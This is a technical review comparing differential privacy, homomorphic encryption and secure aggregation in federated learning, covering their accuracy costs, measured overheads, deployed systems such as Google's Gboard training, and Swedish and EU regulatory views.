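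The budgets in the last column are also hard to compare directly. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that if n clients each add enough noise for a local budget of ε, the released model has a central budget of about ε/√n. By this rough rule, the ten stations' local budget of 63 gives about 20 against anyone who sees only the model. The central version achieved about the same accuracy at half that budget. But against the server, local noise gives a budget of 63, while central noise gives no protection unless the secure hardware works.

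### Clients, rounds and the size of the budget

Accuracy often drops sharply once the privacy budget (ε) falls below a certain point. In *GraMFedDHAR* (2025), which trains models to recognise people's activities from sensor data, accuracy was above 95% without noise and 90% at ε = 2.5, but about 50% or less at ε = 0.1.

The number of clients per round matters most for central noise, because the server divides a fixed amount of noise by the number of updates. Zhang's group had ten clients and varied how many took part in each round, with ε fixed at 10. With three participants, accuracy on MNIST was 48% under central noise and 78% under local noise. With nine, it was 97% and 75%. Accuracy under local noise probably fell slightly because clients who take part more often must add more noise each time to stay within the same privacy budget.

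Lei's group found the same dependence. When stations were often offline, the server could update the model as soon as K of them had reported. With central noise, the model failed when K was three or less and reached an R² of 0.85 to 0.87 when K was at least eight. Waiting for more stations slowed training, and when connections were poor, a run that waited for all ten did not finish in time.

Longer training helps only up to a point. Under central noise at ε = 10, Zhang's MNIST model reached 91% accuracy after 10 rounds and 93% after 20, then fell to 87% after 50. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn, accuracy was still rising, from 73% after 20 rounds to 77% after 50. A developer can't find the best number of rounds without trying several, and each trial uses some of the privacy budget unless it runs on public data.

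Developers can also vary the noise during training. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) found that fixed local noise made training unstable and diagnoses less accurate, especially at small privacy budgets. Adaptive noise improved accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points over fixed noise at the same budget.

### Pretraining and language models

A model that has learned general features from public data needs fewer noisy steps on private data. This helps explain why the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models of Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle lost less than five points of accuracy at ε = 10. Pretraining was not enough for Lei's leaf model, which also started from public images but, with local noise, still performed worse than any single site's model.

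Federated training can lose much of this advantage. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) studied LoRA, which trains small extra matrices and leaves a large model's own weights unchanged. The experiments trained Swin-T, an image transformer, on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3. Private LoRA reached 76.1% accuracy with all the data in one place, but 45.4% in a federated setting with the same noise multiplier and clipping limit. A modified method, LA-LoRA, raised the federated result by 11.2 points and the centralised one by 1.2.

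VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google released in 2025, is the largest test of adding noise from the very start of training. Google trained it centrally, so it shows what is possible when a trusted developer holds all the data. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. This unit is narrow because a long document may fill several sequences. The training mixture could also repeat a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately.

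Google kept the loss manageable with very large batches, which averaged about 518,000 sequences. With a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a billion parameters, the noise vector in the average gradient was only about 4% as long as the clipping limit C. If each sequence had belonged to a different client who added the same noise locally, it would have been about 27 times as long as C, and the model would probably have learned nothing.

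| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no noise | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Only part of its gap to Gemma 3 is due to noise, because VaultGemma also uses the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe. To look for memorised text, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing small differences. Google found none, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some.

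VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored texts by the share of their statements that were correct. VaultGemma scored 4.6 to 10.9 percentage points below Gemma 3 on three sets of topics. It scored about the same as GPT-2 on science topics, at about 39%, but well above GPT-2 on topics about AI. The likely reason for the extra errors is that a rare fact appears in only a few training sequences, and the noise hides the influence of any one of them.

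### Rare cases lose the most

If noise removes patterns that appear in only a few records, it should also make predictions less accurate for unusual patients. Earlier studies, several of them cited in the medical imaging paper *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), found that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others, and that imbalanced data contribute to this.

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), Sharma, Pajula and colleagues used Swedish health records to predict who would develop serious heart disease within four years. They divided 660,427 people among four clients, one per county, and 6.4% of these people later developed the disease. Their main score was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person who developed the disease above a random person who did not, so random guessing scores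 0.5.

| Model and defence | AUC | Ill people it flagged | Healthy people it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no defence | 0.680 | 18.4% | 89.7% |
| Neural network, local noise | 0.657 | 7.9% | 89.6% |
| Neural network, CKKS encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 90.1% |
| Logistic regression, no defence | 0.663 | 20.4% | 89.2% |
| Logistic regression, local noise | 0.623 | 1.8% | 98.8% |
| Logistic regression, CKKS encryption | 0.664 | 20.5% | 89.3% |

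Local noise reduced the neural network's AUC by only 0.023, but the network detected fewer than half as many of the people who became ill as it did without noise. The logistic regression trained with noise predicted that almost no one would become ill. A hospital that checked only AUC or overall accuracy would miss most of this decline in detection.

The privacy Sharma's group got in return was also weak. For the neural network, clients used ε = 1 in each of 250 rounds, which by simple addition gives a total of 250. For logistic regression, the group chose ε = 10,000. The models had only 66 and 11 parameters, and the group found the smaller one more sensitive to noise.

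### Medical images at very large budgets

Some researchers accept a very large privacy budget (ε) and use differential privacy only to stop reconstruction. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller and colleagues (2023) argue that patients worry much more about having their scans rebuilt than about being identified as part of a dataset. They also suspect that hospitals avoid differential privacy for fear of losing diagnostic accuracy. They therefore tested attackers who know less than the informed attacker in the proofs. They found that, with very large budgets, models for complex imaging tasks can diagnose very well while reconstruction still fails. Some noise is therefore much better than none, even when the formal guarantee against membership inference is worthless.

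Later work gives a rough guide to how large a privacy budget is too large. For linear models, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli found a threshold where ρ equals the effective dimension of the data. A ρ of 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, corresponds to an ε of about 3,400 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That is within the range where the gradient attack of Hayes and colleagues began to work on such pictures.

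A greyscale scan of 224 × 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, which would put the threshold near ε = 52,000. But scans of one body part look alike, and if they varied in only 200 effective dimensions and the attacker knew which ones, the threshold would fall to about 300. So a hospital cannot assume that a privacy budget that is safe for another hospital's images is safe for its own. Bourne and Allison's lower bound on reconstruction error is a better guide because it depends on the particular dataset.

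Harenčák and colleagues left out ε. They added Gaussian noise to the gradients of a small image classifier with random weights and attacked it with the 2019 method of Zhu's group. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images began to blur at a noise variance of 0.001, and at 0.007 they looked like random noise. Accuracy began to fall at about the same level. Deleting the smallest gradient values worked less well. When the clients deleted 87% of the values, accuracy was 3.6% lower in relative terms, but the images were still clear. The images disappeared at about 90%, and at the strongest setting accuracy was 7.9% lower.

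In the experiments by Harenčák's group, noise appears to do almost no harm to accuracy, but the group measured accuracy after a single federated round, so the results do not include the harm from many noisy rounds. The clients also did not clip their gradients. The attack is old and weak, and it also failed on a segmentation network with no defence. The group states that it offers no formal guarantee and that other attacks may do better.

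### Accuracy under encryption

Encryption changed accuracy very little. In the Swedish study, the neural network trained with CKKS scored 0.006 higher than the one without encryption, a difference smaller than the variation between counties. Harenčák and colleagues added encrypted numbers 10,000 times and found an error of about 10⁻¹⁴.

Schemes that handle only whole numbers can lose a little more accuracy because clients have to round their updates first. *Federated Learning* (2025), a paper on hybrid encryption, tested BFV, a whole-number relative of CKKS. It also tested a hybrid in which clients encrypt with a fast conventional cipher, PASTA, and the server converts the result into BFV before adding. After ten rounds, accuracy was 99.00% without encryption, 98.21% with BFV and 97.39% with the hybrid. Compared with BFV alone, the hybrid halved total traffic and cut clients' encryption time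 from 3.18 seconds to 0.33, but it made the server's work much slower.

### Time and traffic

The overhead of encryption depends mainly on how many numbers a scheme packs into each ciphertext. Harenčák's group found Paillier far slower than CKKS. At the speed the group measured with a 2,048-bit key, one client would need over nine days to encrypt a single update of ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters. Packing 68 numbers into each ciphertext would cut this to about three hours, which is still too long for a model that trains for hundreds of rounds.

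BatchCrypt (2020) used packing to make training 23 to 93 times faster than with the ordinary Paillier version of the FATE platform. It also cut traffic by a factor of 66 to 101, and rounding reduced accuracy by less than 1%. FedML-HE (2023) used selective encryption, which reduced the overhead by a factor of about 10 for the image network ResNet-50 and up to 40 for the language model BERT. *Efficient Federated Learning with Low-Rank Updates under Homomorphic Encryption* (Ahmed, Alsharkawy and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each update before encryption by representing it with smaller matrices.

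Some newer systems encrypt so little data that encryption adds little computing time. *FedHENet* (2026) needs only one round of communication. With ten clients on CIFAR-10, encryption made its messages 2.25 times larger and added less than 5% to the computing time. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025), three clients with tissue images encrypt a summary of 768 numbers for each image instead of a model update. They encrypt the summaries once, which takes about 22 seconds. Spread over 30 epochs, this adds 0.73 seconds, or 6.5%, to a training epoch of about 11 seconds.

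Encrypted updates can also be large for small models. In the Swedish study, the neural network's 66 parameters take up 264 bytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers, but each encrypted update was about 5.4 megabytes, some 20,000 times larger. A CKKS ciphertext at the study's settings has room for 4,096 numbers and is the same size however many it holds. The study also reports 1.8 kilobytes for the encrypted logistic regression, but a single ciphertext at those settings takes up roughly 200 kilobytes, so the figure is probably a mistake or describes something else.

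Training the neural network took 10.5 hours without a defence, 17.4 hours with local noise and 17.7 hours with encryption. Encrypting and decrypting an update took 0.02 seconds, or five seconds over 250 rounds, and adding noise to 66 numbers takes almost no time. Sharma and colleagues attribute the longer time partly to encryption, but most of the extra seven hours must have come from something else, perhaps slow connections or shared machines. For logistic regression, all three versions took between 18 and 20 minutes, and the encrypted one was the fastest.

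Masking needs less computation. Zhang's group tested its masking system, Beskar, which uses signatures and key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers. With 1,000 clients and updates of 16,000 numbers, each client spent 134 milliseconds per round. This fell to 2 milliseconds when clients prepared their masks and parts of their signatures in advance. The time for the three helper nodes that let the server remove the masks fell from 43 seconds to 35 milliseconds. The preparation work still has to be done during set-up, and most models are much larger than 16,000 numbers.

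### Heart data and the 1,200% figure

*Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that encryption could add up to 1,200% to the cost of training on heart recordings. The figure comes from a doctoral project at Istanbul Technical University, summarised in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026). The model learned to diagnose heart conditions from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 electrocardiograms from 18,869 patients. Yüksel simulated several hospitals, used CKKS to encrypt the values they exchanged, and tested four ways of dividing the data.

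| How the data are divided | Accuracy with CKKS | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals hold different patients | 97.82% | +30% |
| Hospitals hold different information about the same patients | 99.91% | +456% |
| Patients divided among hospitals, plus one that holds ECG features for all of them | 98.18% | +58% |
| A mixed division in which one hospital also acts as the server and holds the diagnoses | 97.09% | +1,200% |

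Only the row where hospitals hold different patients describes federated averaging, the kind of training that the rest of this comparison covers. When hospitals hold different information about the same patients, none of them can calculate a complete update alone, so they have to exchange encrypted intermediate results during training. This requires much more encryption and decryption. The 1,200% overhead, meaning that training takes 13 times the resources, applies only to the most complicated arrangement. *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026), the journal paper behind these results, mentions overheads of 30% to 456% in its abstract but not the 1,200%.

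Other work confirms that how the data is divided matters more than the encryption itself. *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (2025) trained decision trees on encrypted values. Computation was orders of magnitude faster when clients held different rows of a table than when they held different columns. Even for the dataset with the highest encryption overhead, computation with divided rows took only about 5% as long as with divided columns.

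Yüksel compares accuracy with that of a model trained on all the data in one place (98.46%), not with federated training without encryption, so the figures don't isolate the effect of encryption. One federated model was even more accurate than the model trained in one place, so the way the data were divided must have changed the task. Zorz adds that real hospitals have messier data and networks than a simulation, which would probably make performance worse.

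### Measured costs for each defence

The figures in this table come from different tasks, models and computers, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. A drop of 0.04 in R² is not comparable to a drop of four percentage points in accuracy, and the percentage of extra time depends on how long training took without a defence. Only rows from the same study are comparable, and even there the privacy budgets may refer to protection against different attackers. Adding noise does not change how many numbers an update contains, so it causes no extra traffic.

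| Defence | Study and setting | Change in accuracy | Extra time | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise | Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 5 clients, ε = 10 per record | 83% to 20% | Not given | None |
| Central noise | The same | 83% to 77% | Not given | None |
| Local noise | Lei and colleagues, water loss, 10 clients, ε ≈ 63 per record | R² 0.88 to 0.83 | Not given | None |
| Central noise | The same, ε = 10.49 per record | R² 0.88 to 0.84 | Not given | None |
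| Local noise | Sharma and colleagues, heart disease, 4 clients, neural network, ε = 1 per round | AUC 0.680 to 0.657 | +66%, mostly not from the noise | None |
| CKKS | The same, no noise | AUC 0.680 to 0.686 | +69%, mostly not from encryption | 264 bytes to 5.4 MB per update |
| CKKS | Yüksel, ECGs, hospitals with different patients | 97.82%, against 98.46% with pooled data | +30% | Not given |
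| Homomorphic encryption | *FedHENet*, CIFAR-10, 10 clients | Not given | Under 5% | 2.25 times |
| BFV | *Federated Learning*, 10 rounds | 99.00% to 98.21% | 3.18 s to encrypt | Twice that of the hybrid version |
| Paillier, 2,048-bit key | Harenčák and colleagues, 100,000 parameters | Rounding only | Over 2 hours per update | 128 times without packing |
| Masking | Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 clients, 16,000 numbers | Rounding only | 2 ms per client after preparation | 1.73 times in the 2017 design, for 1,024 clients |

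## Evidence from deployed systems and regulators

Deployed systems show which defences organisations find practical and trust with real users' data, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a defence works. A server operator can attack stored updates on their own computers without the clients noticing, and would have little reason to announce a success. A lack of reported reconstructions from a working system could therefore mean that the defence held, that nobody attacked it, or that an attack succeeded and was never disclosed.

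### Local noise for counting

Google brought local noise into wide use in 2014 with RAPPOR, which collected security statistics from its Chrome browser. Browsers used randomised response, a survey technique in which some answers are deliberately false. Each browser reused one randomised version of its answer, because fresh noise in every report would have let Google average it away. Google has since retired RAPPOR.

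Apple followed in 2017. Its devices add local noise to reports about popular emoji, new words, websites that drain the battery and the types of health data people record. At the time, Apple allowed an ε of between 2 and 8 for each contribution, depending on the feature, and a device could contribute every day. The guarantee covered each contribution separately, so a person's total ε could grow over time. At ε = 4 a day, simple addition gives a total of 120 after a month. Microsoft has also used local noise to collect statistics on how people use Windows apps.

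All of these systems count things, and local noise works well for counting when there are enough devices. If ten million phones answer a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, each phone reports its true answer 73% of the time, and the estimated share of "yes" answers is typically off by 0.03 percentage points. A model update, by contrast, contains millions of numbers, and far fewer phones contribute to each round. Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, with 6,500 phones per round. If every phone added the full noise, the noise in the average would be about 81 (√6,500) times larger than with central noise.

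Apple's researchers designed local noise for training, but with privacy budgets in the hundreds or higher. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) briefly report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Apple has also trained models for Siri and its QuickType keyboard with a federated system, but they do not say how Apple protected the updates. At small budgets, almost all known uses of local noise are for counting.

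### Google's keyboard models

Daly and colleagues at Google compare two generations of the system that trains Gboard's models. In the older one, phones computed gradients and sent them to the server, and Google used secure aggregation and distributed noise to limit what the server could see. With considerable effort, a phone's owner could check that the app applied secure aggregation, but nobody outside Google could check what the server did.

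The new system moves training into trusted execution environments on Google's servers. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides its memory from the rest of the machine and can prove which program it is running. Each phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in a trusted execution environment. The phone checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and an access policy, which contains the full training program. It then encrypts its training examples, ties them to that policy and uploads them. The key service gives decryption keys only to trusted execution environments running the listed program. That program trains the model, adds central noise and releases the noisy result.

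Unlike with ordinary central noise, Google's staff have no individual updates to attack, because secure hardware adds the noise and they see only the noisy models. Surrounding one phone with fake participants does not help an attacker either, because the hardware adds the full noise whatever the other uploads contain.

In exchange, the training data leaves the phone. In 2024 Google proposed a new definition of federated learning, based on clients' control over their data rather than on where the computation happens. Someone who broke into the secure hardware could read what people had typed without reconstructing it from gradients. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses, including side channels, through which a running program leaks clues such as its timing. To limit exposure, the key service stops issuing keys after a set period, such as 30 days,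 but Google enforces this limit only on a best-effort basis.

### What the new system gained

Collecting the data before training reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. In the older system, phones could take part only when they were charging and on Wi-Fi, and at most once every six days. Some took part much more often than others, and the noise had to be large enough to protect the phone that took part most. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, that phone took part eight times. In the new system, Google had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any, so no phone's data was used more than three times.

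Google reports its privacy budgets as ρ, the measure also used in proofs about Gaussian noise. The table converts ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻⁸, which is small enough for this many devices. The guarantee covers everything one device contributes.

| | Older system | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model, 3,000 rounds: devices that contributed | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million over about 6 days |
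| English model, 5,000 rounds: most rounds for one device | 8 | 3 |
| The same: noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English models compared in live use: ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| The same: approximate ε | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| The same: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the live comparison, with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed equally fast with both models and corrected the models' suggestions about equally often. The threefold reduction in budget that Daly and colleagues describe is in ρ. Because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ, it fell by less than half.

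The limit on reconstruction improved more. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret on someone's phone before seeing the released models, the bound from ρ limits the chance afterwards to about 200 in a million under the old budget and 25 in a million under the new one. If the attacker has already narrowed the secret to ten equally likely candidates, the new limit is still 33%. If the hardware is secure, these limits apply to anyone who sees the models, including Google's own staff.

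The test compared two private models, so it does not show how much accuracy Google lost by adding noise. Google has used the new system for small models, with up to 10 million parameters, and Daly's group expects that training much larger ones efficiently may need graphics processors inside the secure hardware.

### What outsiders can check

An auditor can read the training program in the public log and see how it adds noise and enforces a maximum ρ, which is 0.58 in the paper's example. The auditor can also rebuild the surrounding software from public source code and confirm that it matches the version in the log. The auditor can do both without a phone that takes part in training.

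Google can load settings that are not public while the program is running, and confidential code that processes each user's data separately. An auditor has to check from the public program that neither can weaken the privacy guarantee. The confidential code cannot do so if the program limits each device's contribution afterwards, because the limit holds whatever the code does. For the same reason, a malicious server cannot defeat clipping by manipulating the model.

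The designers also had to prevent staff from restarting training to obtain extra results. If the program released the same round twice with fresh noise, anyone could average the two versions to remove some of the noise. The key service therefore keeps a record of the latest release. If the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206, it can resume from the encrypted data it saved after rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier.

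Staff can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so Google cannot claim the smaller ε that comes from secretly choosing participants at random. Outsiders also have to trust AMD and Intel, which make the hardware. People benefit from the public log only if someone uses it to carry out an audit.

### Encrypted computation among hospitals, banks and drug companies

Groups of organisations more often choose encryption, because they want exact results and usually know each other. Many published examples compute statistics or look up records, but relatively few train a model. SOU's *En stärkt förmåga til modern datadelning* (2026), the report of a Swedish government inquiry into privacy-enhancing technology, collects several of these examples.

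A German and an Italian hospital analysed the treatment of patients with cancer that had spread to the adrenal glands. They encrypted their data and divided the calculation among three servers, each of which handled only part of the information. The hospitals received only totals and averages. The researchers found that the method allowed a collaboration that confidentiality rules would otherwise have blocked, but that installing it took expertise, and that the ethics approvals and contracts took a lot of work because the technology was new.

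Two Dutch government agencies have moved beyond a pilot and now use encrypted computation to find pensioners who qualify for an income supplement that only about half of those entitled had claimed. One agency knows who lives together, and the other knows their incomes. The first agency receives a list of households below the income threshold without learning what anyone earns.

Banks are mostly still experimenting. Mastercard and Singapore's digital regulator tested homomorphic encryption for sharing financial crime information between Singapore, India, the United States and the United Kingdom. They judged it promising but had problems with key management and bank secrecy rules. FF News' *Swift AI Innovation Creates Blueprint for Banks to Stop Fraud Faster* reports that Swift, the international payments network, ran anti-fraud experiments with 13 financial institutions, and that some of the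 experiments combined federated learning with other privacy technology.

Norway's data protection authority worked with a project in which banks would take turns training a shared anti-money-laundering model, with a check for data leaks after each turn. In 2022 the authority concluded that the risk of reconstruction was low but hard to assess. Unlike averaging, taking turns lets the second bank see exactly what the first bank changed if it knows the starting model, because it can subtract that model from the one it receives.

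In MELLODDY, the best-known example from the drug industry, ten pharmaceutical companies trained models between 2019 and 2022 to predict how molecules behave. They used secure aggregation for the shared part of the model, and each company kept the rest private. The main secrets were the companies' chemical compounds, not personal data.

The SOU inquiry still considers homomorphic encryption impractical outside special cases, although the technology is improving faster than experts had expected. The inquiry found only one company in the EU that specialises in it. Public bodies told the inquiry that they were unsure how strong encryption has to be and worried that someone might break it later. The weaknesses AI systems found in widely used cryptography in 2026 make that worry more reasonable.

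### The Swedish readmission model

In 2022, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to jointly train a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They worked with AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, chose the project for its first regulatory sandbox, in which it advises on how the law applies to a new technology.

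IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) describes a plan in which two healthcare providers would each train a model on their own patients' records, including details such as sex, age and length of stay, and a central server would combine the weights. The providers used no real patient data during the project, so IMY assessed a design rather than an actual leak.

IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. But it concluded that the weights could "remember" personal data, so each provider might be disclosing patient data to the other by sharing them. Such disclosure needs a legal basis, and Swedish law generally treats patient data as secret. IMY did not examine whether an exception to secrecy might apply, and stressed that its conclusion did not cover all federated learning.

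*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that the project was "not extended" as a result of IMY's concern about gradient inversion. IMY's report names two other attacks, membership inference and model inversion, both of which start from the shared model. The providers estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks, and might still fail.

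The model inversion attack that IMY describes is weak. The attacker changes the details of an invented patient until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then concludes that such a patient was probably in the training data. But a model that has learned general patterns will also give a high score to a very ill patient it has never seen.

A stronger attack was possible because, with only two participants and an equally weighted average, each provider could calculate the other's weights exactly and try to reconstruct records from the change in them, as a server could. Many training steps on many patients would make the reconstruction less accurate, but a record with a few columns has fewer possible values to search than a photograph.

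Encrypted aggregation would not have stopped this attack, but noise would have made it harder. With two clients, local noise would have left the average only √2 (about 1.4) times as noisy as central noise, without requiring the providers to trust the server. Whether the model would still have been useful depends on how many patients each provider had and how strict an ε they chose. In *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, Brännvall, Linge and Östman responded to IMY's concerns by testing differential privacy and homomorphic encryption on standard machine-learning models. AI Sweden lists LeakPro, a project on patient confidentiality, among the sandbox's results. LeakPro now includes the attack code from the *Practical Feasibility* experiments.

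### How the Swedish position has changed

IMY's later publications are more encouraging about privacy technology in general, but they do not reverse its finding about the two hospitals. IMY's *Betrodda exekveringsmiljöer för uppkopplade fordon* (2026) calls such technology a central tool for meeting the security requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That project concerned Volvo trucks that would send video to secure hardware run by a mobile operator, not federated learning. IMY has also recommended that Sweden invest in privacy-enhancing technology and reduce legal uncertainty through clear guidance, according to a document published by Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament.

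The clearest change came from the government inquiry, whose experts included an IMY specialist. It noted that the hospital project had not tested any additional protection alongside federated learning, and that doing so might have changed the conclusion. The inquiry still repeated IMY's warning that models can retain personal data, and recommended combining federated learning with other protections.

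Swedish law also gives encryption an advantage over noise until someone decrypts the model. According to the SOU inquiry, secret information does not count as disclosed while encryption prevents the recipient from reading it. A hospital could therefore send encrypted updates to an outside server with more legal confidence than noisy ones, for which it would have to show that the noise was sufficient.

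### Official guidance

In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency published *TechDispatch #1/2025*, a paper on federated learning. It presents the method as promising, particularly for sensitive data, because the raw data stays where it is.

The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, has set a stricter standard for AI models in general. An organisation that calls its model anonymous must be able to show that nobody can extract personal data from it, and should consider testing this with attacks. The Swedish inquiry notes that no general guidelines exist for such tests. Britain's data protection regulator suggests a "motivated intruder" test, in which a reasonably competent person without specialist knowledge tries to identify people from publicly available information.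 A federated system could pass that test and still be vulnerable to reconstruction, since the likely attacker is a specialist who already holds the updates.

The British government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* separates input privacy, which protects data during training, from output privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals about people. Encrypted aggregation provides input privacy and central noise provides output privacy. An organisation that needs both has to combine them or use local noise.

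The most detailed official document on noise-based defences is NIST's Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025). It presents a differential privacy guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of protection at the top and practical matters such as security and data collection at the bottom. A small ε gives little protection if the lower layers fail. For example, Google's ε of 4.2 protects people from Google's staff only if the secure hardware works.

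Regulators have not settled how large an ε is acceptable for patient data. The Swedish inquiry proposes that the National Board of Health and Welfare explore differential privacy in healthcare, partly because hospitals need clear guidance on how much privacy loss to accept. It also proposes that the Swedish Tax Agency build a shared service that lets public bodies compute on encrypted data without developing the technology themselves.
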